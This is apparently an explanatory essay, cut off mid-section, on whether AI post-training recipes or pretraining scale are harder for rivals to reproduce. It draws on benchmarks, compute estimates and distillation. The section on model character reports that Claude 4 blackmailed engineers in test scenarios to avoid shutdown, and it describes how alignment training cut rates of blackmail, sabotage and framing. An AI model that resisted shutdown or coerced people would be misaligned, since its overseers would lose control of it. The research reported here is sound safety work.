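### Models of GPT-3's size in 2022

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in 2020. Rivals matched its size in about two years. By the summer of 2022, Meta had released OPT, an open model of the same size, and the research collaboration BigScience had released BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters.

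Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested both models alongside OpenAI's newer instruct models in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). They gave 30 models from 12 organisations the same prompts, usually with five worked examples. The benchmark's 16 main tests covered tasks such as answering questions, summarising and classifying text. They then compared the models in pairs on each test and counted how often each model was more accurate.

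OpenAI's instruct model text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of these comparisons. A base model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion parameters came second, and an instruct model from Anthropic with only 52 billion came third. OPT was the most accurate open model overall, while BLOOM was near the bottom of the top ten. Yet OPT and BLOOM were among the best of all 30 models at predicting ordinary text, which is what pretraining teaches. (That comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the models had trained on one of the text collections used to test them.)

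Liang and colleagues conclude that instruct training and human feedback are an efficient way to make a model more accurate. The results for OPT and BLOOM show that matching GPT-3's size wasn't enough to match OpenAI's instruct models. But neither model had instruct training, so these results can't show whether Meta or BigScience would have found OpenAI's recipe hard to copy.

HELM also contains evidence in favour of size. The 530-billion-parameter base model was clearly better than Anthropic's smaller instruct model at recalling facts.

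| Test of factual recall | Anthropic, 52 billion, instruct | Microsoft and NVIDIA, 530 billion, base |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions, with no text to consult | 28.7% | 38.5% |
| WikiFact | 22.3% | 34.3% |

However, text-davinci-002 did best on all the knowledge tests, so an instruct model could lead there too. OpenAI hadn't disclosed its size.

Within each family of models, the larger version was always more accurate, and all ten of the top models had at least 50 billion parameters. Across families, size predicted accuracy poorly. Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model ranked in the top five, well ahead of the larger BLOOM, although neither had instruct training. Something else, perhaps better pretraining data, must have made up for its smaller size, and the same could be true of Anthropic's model.

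Training on code complicates the comparison further. OpenAI is widely understood to have trained text-davinci-002 on a lot of code, and its scores fit that. On grade-school mathematics, OpenAI's code model code-davinci-002 got 52.1% and text-davinci-002 got 35.0%, while no other model got more than 16%. Anthropic's model also had instruct training, so that alone can't explain text-davinci-002's large lead in mathematics.

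### Converting an improvement into pretraining compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a common unit for such comparisons, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with computing power $C$ and then improves it in some other way. Let $C'$ be the computing power that would have produced the same score through pretraining alone. The gain is

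$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the method improved the model as much as using five times the pretraining compute would have. A method that made no difference would have a gain of 1.

The researchers relied on published scores instead of running their own experiments, and those scores often give only a lower bound on the gain. InstructGPT is a convenient case because OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the computing power used was proportional to the number of parameters. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times larger, on TruthfulQA and two summarising tests, so the gain on those tests was more than 130.

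Davidson and colleagues estimate that, judged by people's preferences, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 3,900-fold increase in size would have. They reached this figure by multiplying the gain from supervised fine-tuning, equivalent to more than a 30-fold increase in size, by the further gain from reinforcement learning, equivalent to more than a 130-fold increase. On many standard language benchmarks, they found no gain.

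The figure of 3,900 comes from a measure that was bound to favour InstructGPT, which reinforcement learning had trained to produce answers that people prefer. The gain also becomes enormous when extra pretraining barely raises the score. Suppose a recipe adds 20 points on some test. If ten times the pretraining compute would add 10 points, the recipe's gain is $10^{20/10}$, or 100. If it would add only 2 points, the gain is $10^{20/2}$, or ten billion.

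Preferences are close to that second case. The figure is high mostly because the recipe is compared with more pretraining, which is a very poor way to get answers that people like. A larger base model still tends to continue a request instead of answering it.

The same problem affects other methods. Google fine-tuned its PaLM model on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific papers, and a simple extrapolation from its scores gives a gain of 5 on grade-school mathematics but 1,700 on competition problems. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raises the gain on competition problems to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausible, but think that, taken together, they show post-training often helps as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in pretraining.

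They put the computing cost of training InstructGPT at about 0.3% of GPT-3's, not counting the work of the contractors and researchers.

### Different recipes on the same base

The comparison is cleaner when two teams start from the same base model. Tülu 3 comes close to this, because the Allen Institute built it from the same Llama 3.1 base models that Meta used for its own instruct versions. The institute reported that Tülu 3 outperformed Meta's versions on average across the institute's chosen benchmarks.

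This counts against the claim that a good recipe is very hard to reproduce. Within about four months of Llama 3.1's release, a nonprofit institute had matched Meta's recipe by this measure, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost if Lambert's estimates are right. But the institute chose the tests, and a benchmark average covers little of what people notice in a product, such as tone or how it handles a long conversation. The institute could also train on answers from other companies' models, so it didn't have to develop everything itself.

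The recipe also worked on the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. In January 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced that the resulting model had surpassed DeepSeek V3. Because DeepSeek V3 was built on a different base model, we can't tell from this result how much of the lead came from the recipe and how much from pretraining.

OLMoE's average rose from 35 to 48 with a new version that, according to Ai2, had both the Tülu 3 recipe and a new midtraining mix. The new mix changed the base model, so the two averages don't show how much of the improvement came from the recipe. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Ai2's model card, *OLMoE 1B 7B 0125 DPO*, gives averages of 38.44 for the old instruct model and 45.62 for the new one. That is a rise of 7 points instead of 13, probably because the two sets of averages cover different tests.

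Companies that keep improving one base model provide a different kind of evidence. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in remarks quoted by Interconnects that most of the improvement in that model and its predecessor came from post-training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o as their base, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of progress. SemiAnalysis' analysts are outside OpenAI, though, and others think o3 may have had a newer base.

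If o1 does come from GPT-4o, comparing the two gives an estimate of what training a model to reason is worth. Epoch AI, a research institute, measured this as a compute-equivalent gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 and centred on 10.

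Part of this gain comes from letting the model write more before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to the training and to the longer output. The two effects multiply, so a total gain of 10 would mean a factor of about 3 from each.

That matters for the comparison with scale, because a company pays for pretraining once but pays for long answers every time somebody uses the model. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer answers useful, and that matching the gain from 100 times more compute at the time of use takes about 10,000 times more training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

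### When pretraining does part of the work

Comparing a base model with its own instruct version has become less informative as developers have expanded pretraining and added instruction data to it.

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruct versions of models with one to two billion parameters on the multiple-choice form of MMLU. Instruct training clearly improved the scores of models with relatively little pretraining, such as Gemma 3 1B (2 trillion tokens) and Llama 3.2 1B (9 trillion). The improvement was negligible or absent for models pretrained on more than 10 trillion tokens.

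The multiple-choice format seems to be the obstacle for the less trained models. SmolLM2, another small model, picked the right letter from A to D more often than chance only after about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining. When researchers instead measured the probability that a model gave to the text of the correct answer, scores levelled off much earlier. HELM shows that a large base model can have the same difficulty. OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when the researchers scored each ending separately, but 30.2%, close to chance, when they listed all the endings together as in an exam.

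So for a model with less pretraining, part of the measured benefit of instruct training is learning how to take the test. Podolskiy and colleagues suggest that a model given enough text learns this during pretraining. Their own model, Gamayun, had only about 2.6 trillion tokens of pretraining, so they generated about 380,000 multiple-choice questions, which made up about 16% of its fine-tuning data. They based the questions only on documents Gamayun had already been trained on, to avoid teaching it new facts at that stage.

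Adding instruction data to the pretraining mix could have the same effect as adding more text. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* describes midtraining data that include some of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix, so the base model learns from part of the recipe before post-training starts. Podolskiy and colleagues also found that adding instruction data late in Gamayun's pretraining helped. Several of the models with the most pretraining are Qwen models, whose training text seems to include a lot of synthetic material, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its content.

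A small gap between the two versions can therefore mean either that the recipe adds little or that the developer has moved part of it into the base model, so the gap no longer includes that part's effect.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Until about September 2024, pretraining most language models took roughly 100 times more computing power than post-training them, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods for training models to reason then made it worthwhile to spend far more on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would give about the same result as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training.

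This would explain why GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on tasks such as coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to the larger GPT-4.5 because it ran short of time, computing power for experiments and good training data. Tests take longer on a larger model because it generates practice responses more slowly, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

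If this account is right, OpenAI already had the larger base model but couldn't adapt its best recipe to it fast enough, which supports the claim that a recipe can be harder to get right than scale. But Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, and OpenAI may have chosen a smaller model just because it is cheaper to run.

The computing power used for post-training has grown quickly. One estimate that Epoch AI cites puts the growth at tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining's computing power would match it in eight months. A rival would then need a great many chips to copy the recipe, not just the base model.

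*Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the coding company Cursor, reports that post-training the model used more computing power than pretraining its base. It also reports 20 times more reinforcement learning than for Composer 1, on the same base. Post-training would more easily exceed pretraining if the base model were small, so Composer 1.5 may not be typical of the largest models.

| Model | Post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute |
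|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | under 2% |
| Most models until September 2024 | about 1% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | about 19%, by machine time |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% |

The shares aren't exactly comparable, partly because an arithmetic operation costs more in reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes to generating responses token by token, which uses chips less efficiently. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that pretraining gets 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that reinforcement learning gets considerably less. A laboratory that divided its operations equally between the two would therefore spend more money on reinforcement learning.

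These shares also cover only final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Some of the saving on pretraining may have gone into experiments.

Video models account for much of MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs, which seemed to show that followers can skip such experiments. About 40% of the spending on final runs went into a single video model. Without the company's video models, Denain and Wu put the share at about 12% instead of 23%. The 12% figure is too low because they couldn't also remove the research spending on video from the total.

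### Finding the best division

Nobody outside the large laboratories can afford to test many ways of dividing a large budget. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess as a cheap substitute. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was correct. The researchers repeated this with 36 combinations of model size (20 million to 680 million parameters) and pretraining.

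For the smallest model, the best share of the training budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With little pretraining, the model was too weak to benefit much from reinforcement learning, so it gained more from pretraining on more games. Once the model was reasonably good, further pretraining helped less, and reinforcement learning became the better use of the budget. A formula fitted to all the runs gives a best share of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

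This holds only if the model gets a single attempt at each puzzle. When it got 16 attempts and needed only one to succeed, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining often helped more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also raised the probability of some wrong moves that were already likely.

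The formula itself may matter more for a rival than the best share:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $R$ is the score, measured as the share of puzzles solved, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. $f(L)$ is the score at a fixed reference amount of computing power, $C_{\text{ref}}$. It depends on $L$, the pretrained model's loss at predicting human games. $g(N,T)$ is the rise in score for each tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$. It grows with the number of parameters $N$, and more strongly with the number of pretraining tokens $T$.

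Better pretraining therefore raises the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning and adds to the gain from any further increase. If $g$ were 0.05 for one model and 0.10 for another, the same tenfold increase would add 5 points to the first model's score and 10 to the second's.

Reinforcement learning didn't even out the differences between base models, either. As the models received more of it, their final ranking followed their pretraining loss more closely, with the rank correlation rising from 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. Prediction loss was a poor guide to accuracy in HELM, but those models came from different developers and were trained on different data, whereas Shen and colleagues varied only model size and the amount of pretraining.

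They found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters, which they pretrained mostly on mathematical text and tested at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. The models are tiny by current standards. A program can check answers in both chess and mathematics, so the formula may not apply to a model's tone or its judgement about what to refuse.

For skills like these, though, the value of the recipe depends on the base model, so there is no single answer to how much of a model's quality comes from the recipe and how much from scale. A rival that copied a leading recipe exactly but applied it to a weaker base model would gain less from it than the original developer did.

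Cursor's experience with large models suggests the same thing. For Composer 2, the company took the open base model Kimi K2.5, pretrained it further on code and then applied reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that lowering the loss in the extra pretraining improved the results of the reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint. For its next model, Cursor is working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times more total computing power. The company apparently expects a larger model of its own to be worth the cost.

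## Why a recipe is hard to rebuild, and why scale can be harder

Lambert and Timbers both worked on Olmo 3's post-training. On Interconnects in August 2026, Lambert described an existing recipe as fairly stable, because a team can keep adjusting one part at a time, but "hard to rebuild from scratch". There are several plausible reasons for this, some of which also apply to pretraining.

### One loss, many goals

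A pretraining team can measure its progress with one number, the model's average loss per token on unseen text (also called the log-perplexity). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes how well it still tracks models' perceived performance in real use.

The loss falls predictably as computing power grows. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to many small training runs, often in the form

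$$L(C)=E+aC^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the computing power and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $C$ became. Suppose that $E$ is 0.40, the second term is 0.30 and $b$ is 0.05 (all invented numbers). Ten times the computing power multiplies the second term by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, so the loss falls from 0.700 to 0.667. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.638. A team can therefore estimate what a large run will achieve before paying for it.

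Post-training has no equivalent number. An assistant has to write working code, follow odd instructions, refuse some requests and sound pleasant, and training that improves one of these can make another worse. When NVIDIA distilled its specialists into one model, no stopping point was best for every skill. No formula could determine which to use, because the choice depends on how much each skill matters relative to the others. Goals such as tone can be measured only by opinion, and Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with chatty wrong answers shows how badly opinions can mislead.

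The contrast is weaker for single skills. Accuracy in mathematics rose steadily with the number of fine-tuning examples, and Shen and colleagues fitted a formula to reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The pretraining loss also leaves a lot unexplained, because it is an average over all the text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Still, a pretraining team knows whether one run is better than another, which a post-training team often has to debate.

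### Private requests and private judgements

Companies with popular products see what people ask for and where their models fail. They keep those requests private, along with the judgements they buy from experts. OpenAI already had this advantage with InstructGPT, for which customers supplied most of the prompts.

A lack of human data is a modest obstacle for a rival that wants to build a decent assistant. In early 2025, Interconnects reported that all the leading laboratories still used human data in parts of post-training, but that a model could replace people in most stages with a "good enough" result. The Allen Institute, for example, built Tülu 3 without buying any human data.

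Private data probably matters more at the frontier, where the tasks are long and only an expert can tell a good answer from one that is merely plausible. But a rich rival can hire experts too. Timbers said buying data from vendors would probably improve a model, but the Allen Institute didn't have the budget for it, so its problem was a lack of money more than secrecy. Requests from real users are harder to buy, and a company without a popular product has to invent them.

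### Stages that depend on one another

The same fine-tuning data can have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models between pretraining and fine-tuning on synthetic documents about a model spec, a developer's statement of how its model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. A rival who obtained only the fine-tuning data might therefore get a model with a different character from the original.

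Habits can also pass from one model to the next. Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation of why its models mentioned goblins so often. A reward for creative language in "nerdy" contexts made goblin metaphors common in GPT-5.1. Later models trained on earlier models' outputs, which strengthened the habit because the goblin metaphors looked like any other rewarded creative answer. OpenAI changed its training and retired the Nerdy personality. Useful habits may spread in the same way, and a list of training stages wouldn't include them.

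However, there is good evidence that a simple recipe can work on a new base model. The Allen Institute released OLMo 2, which has its own base model, just a month after Tülu 3. When Timbers asked how the team got from one to the other, Lambert replied, "We just applied the recipe." But the recipe had only three stages, and the same people worked on both models, so they already knew what the paper left out.

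Longer recipes are probably harder to reuse elsewhere. Lambert describes industrial post-training as a shocking number of stages that fork and merge. When organisations ask him for advice on their recipes, he tells them he would need to spend 20 hours a week on the details before he could say anything useful. He thinks a recipe is hard to modify even when its developers document it fully. The amount of fine-tuning data also has to change with model size, since larger models mostly need less. Timbers has seen recipes collapse several times because a team changed too much at once.

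### Organising the people

Teams can easily divide modern post-training work, with one group working on mathematics, another on web search and so on, which gives large companies an advantage over small ones. Lambert said that building a complicated recipe means "wrangling an org chart", and that Olmo 3 was already pushing the limits of what the Allen Institute could organise. But more staff need more coordination. NVIDIA's teams built teacher models in parallel, and these turned out to be too different to merge directly.

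Lambert and Timbers spoke from experience, but they had no comparison that isolates the effect of staffing. Roughly 200 people at Meta worked on Llama 3.1, and models from a much smaller team at the Allen Institute then outscored Meta's instruct models. Microsoft's new team avoided most of the problem by training three broad specialist models instead of ten or more narrow ones.

A small company can also rent much of the training infrastructure. Cursor used the infrastructure company Fireworks for its training run, and a service called Tinker lets customers post-train models without running their own cluster. Lambert still estimates that any meaningful training effort costs at least millions or tens of millions of dollars. Most universities can't afford that, but it is a small sum for a company that can pay to pretrain a frontier model.

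### How long one advance took to spread

The spread of reasoning models gives a rough idea of how long rivals need to rebuild a recipe. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that these models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times faster than other models.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tracked each company's progress separately on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups came from the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic about a year later.

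If so, even a company with excellent researchers needed about a year to get the full benefit of a recipe that its competitor had kept secret. But Anthropic may have had too few chips for reinforcement learning at that scale, which would explain part of the delay. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research. DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, then published the method.

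Open models offer a further clue. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a simple formula to their scores:

$$\text{ECI}=a-bL+ct$$

Here $L$ is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences in how models split text into tokens, and $t$ is the release date. These two numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. If some of these developers had a far better recipe that the others couldn't copy, the formula should have fitted less well. The fit therefore suggests that recipes spread quickly among companies that publish a lot. But the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and with scores spread so widely, the remaining 10% could still include real differences between recipes. The study also couldn't include closed models, whose recipes rivals most want.

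### Giving a model a character

A model's character includes how honest it is, what it refuses to do and how it behaves when nobody is watching. Anthropic found character hard to control in Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for a fix.

They think the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour used ordinary chats, while the test had the model act on its own with software tools. In that unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned to expect of an AI from its pretraining text, including science fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

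The researchers first generated scenarios much like the test, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted temptation, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The table gives the average rate of bad behaviour in three scenarios, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

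| Examples added to training | Tokens | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasoning about values | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last set worked best, although it looks least like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma, and the model only gives advice in a chat. Training on this set matched the result of a dataset 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit.

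Most of that success depended on the last step in making the data, when Claude rewrote its own answers. Claude first wrote a user's request, improved it and answered it. It then rewrote the answer while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewrite, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. Skipping the improvement of the request raised the rate only to 2%.

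Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, before teaching it to chat. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in their experiments gains of this kind survived later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to the chats used in reinforcement learning also helped, even though the tools were useless for the user's request.

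The best dataset is less than a millionth the size of Olmo 3's pretraining text, and the method is now public. But nobody could have told from the finished model that advice to users would work better than direct practice, or that one rewriting step mattered so much. A rival would also need a model that can already write answers in the desired character.

Checking a copy is also difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on scenarios like those in a blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A rival that had built a model like Sonnet 4.5 and compared only blackmail rates would have wrongly concluded that it had matched Opus 4.5.

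Anthropic hasn't solved the problem of shaping a model's character either. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability there, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This makes character the strongest evidence that recipes are hard to rebuild. It is also unclear what copying a character would mean, since Anthropic might get a somewhat different one if it trained the same model again.

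### Why scale may be the bigger obstacle

Scale can be harder to copy than a recipe because a company can learn a recipe from others, but to match a cluster of 100,000 chips it has to obtain the chips. DeepSeek, NVIDIA, Xiaomi, Moonshot and the Allen Institute have all described their recipes in detail, and NVIDIA has also released many of its datasets. Engineers take what they know to new jobs. Timbers said that a team with a working reinforcement learning system needs only a few changes to add on-policy distillation. Lambert thinks people can still make great models mostly with supervised fine-tuning, because good work on data can achieve a lot. For basic instruction following, three hand-written rules produced a crude assistant with no training.

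Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives this view a theoretical basis in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many methods used in modern AI are mostly "*harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, a rival with a poor base model has little intelligence to harness. Shen and colleagues found something similar in chess, where better pretraining made each further increase in reinforcement learning more valuable.

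Pretraining also relies on secret know-how, which a rival may need many chips to discover. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, an improvement to a model's design might make training only 1.1 times more efficient at $10^{20}$ operations but 4 times more efficient at $10^{25}$, roughly the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining run. A laboratory that could run only the small test would see a gain of 10% and might well drop the idea. Some know-how therefore comes only with scale, so it is hard to treat know-how and scale as separate obstacles. This may not always hold, since Magic matched DeepSeek's base model without a giant cluster.

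### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from the company's own code. He acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. They can learn from the losses how good the base models are, but not how to train one.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures with a colleague at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. A fall of 0.156 raises the typical probability of the correct next token by 17%, since $e^{0.156}=1.17$, compared with 2% at the older rate. These gains multiply across tokens, so a 100-token passage would become about 9 times more probable in a year at the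 old rate and about 6 million times more probable at the new one.

A scaling law like the one above predicts the opposite. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall in loss should be slightly smaller than the last. So OpenAI must have increased its computing power much faster than before, found better methods, or both.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of research at once, on chips that had accumulated in the meantime. gw offers this simple account as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. If gw is right, one of the best-funded companies in the world was stuck on pretraining for two years despite having plenty of chips and a single loss to guide it.

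The earlier data support the opposite view. *Don't Worry About the Vase* points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The similar loss fits SemiAnalysis' claim that the two models share a base.

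The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, which tends to divide text into fewer, longer tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 125. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 230, their average losses per token are 0.50 and 0.54, and the second looks worse. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The test set was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text. Ivanov got nearly the same result with web text as with code, which weakens that objection, at least for open models.

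His formula also gives an estimate of how much progress came from outside pretraining. At a fixed base-model loss, open models gained 6.9 ECI points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. The first figure is 52% of the second, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. It includes gains from longer answers and from anything developers learned from other companies' models, so the share due to better recipes is probably smaller.

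Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

That omission may explain why OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in the 2026 figures but broad measures of capability didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Models probably learn much of that skill through reinforcement learning. If so, a company that improves its base model still has to do more post-training before users get the full benefit.

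### Meta and the Chinese laboratories

Meta's experience suggests that scale is not the main obstacle to building the best models. The company has vast computing power, but its Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, scored 44 on the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

Chinese laboratories have far less computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Yet DeepSeek estimates that its V4 model is only about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

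The two cases are good evidence that chips alone don't produce a leading model, but much weaker evidence that what's missing is the recipe. Muse Wonder's score reflects its pretraining as well as its post-training, and OpenAI's troubles suggest that a company can have plenty of chips and still pretrain badly. Meta also uses its chips for advertising and social media, and we don't know how many it used for this model. The score of 44 doesn't include the model's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

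The Chinese side of the comparison has problems too. Horinger is a single Huawei site, so its size doesn't show how much computing power DeepSeek or Moonshot can use, at home or abroad. DeepSeek itself estimated the gap of three to six months from reasoning tests, not from the index that ranks Meta, and the gap could be wider for long tasks or for character. DeepSeek is also very good at pretraining, so its success can't be attributed to post-training skill alone. A follower can also save a lot of work by reading what others publish or training on the leading models' answers.

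A more useful comparison would measure the loss of Meta's and DeepSeek's base models on the same new text, as Ivanov did for open models. If Meta's base model were as good as DeepSeek's or better but its finished model were still behind, the recipe would probably be the cause. If Meta's base model were worse, the problem would have started in pretraining, even with Meta's large supply of chips.

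## Copying a rival by training on its outputs

A company that can't reproduce a rival's training process can still buy the rival model's answers and train on them. Two models made this approach popular in March 2023. Researchers at Stanford built Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on examples generated by an OpenAI model. Another academic team built Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 to judge the results and announced that their model had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

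*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports that such claims led many people in the industry to expect that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage. If that expectation had been right, no training recipe would stay hard to copy once a model made with it was on sale.

### What a customer can buy

Developers call this distillation, a term that originally meant training a student model to match the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible token. Paid services usually return only text, so, as Lambert notes on Interconnects, distillation in that strict sense isn't possible.

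In principle, enough text would make up for this. Write $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's. If the student trains on the teacher's responses with the ordinary supervised loss, its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,[-\log p(y\mid x)]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy of the teacher's responses, $H(q)$, doesn't depend on the student. So the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when the student gives every response the same probability as the teacher does.

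Estimating the teacher's probabilities from its responses alone would take far too much text in practice. Suppose that at some point in a response the teacher gives "big" a probability of 0.5, "large" 0.3 and "huge" 0.2. Someone who can see the probabilities learns all three at once, while one response shows only one of the words. Estimating the 0.3 with a standard error of three percentage points would take about 230 responses, all identical up to that word.

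Without the teacher's probabilities, a rival also can't use on-policy distillation as laboratories do with their own specialist models. It can pay to have the teacher grade the student's responses, but it gets a judgement of each whole response instead of a correction at every token.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well a model could imitate a rival by training only on the rival's text. They made two training sets from ChatGPT's outputs. The broad set combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where users posted their chats, with 27,000 answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. The narrow set had 6,000 short trivia questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts about subjects on Wikipedia.

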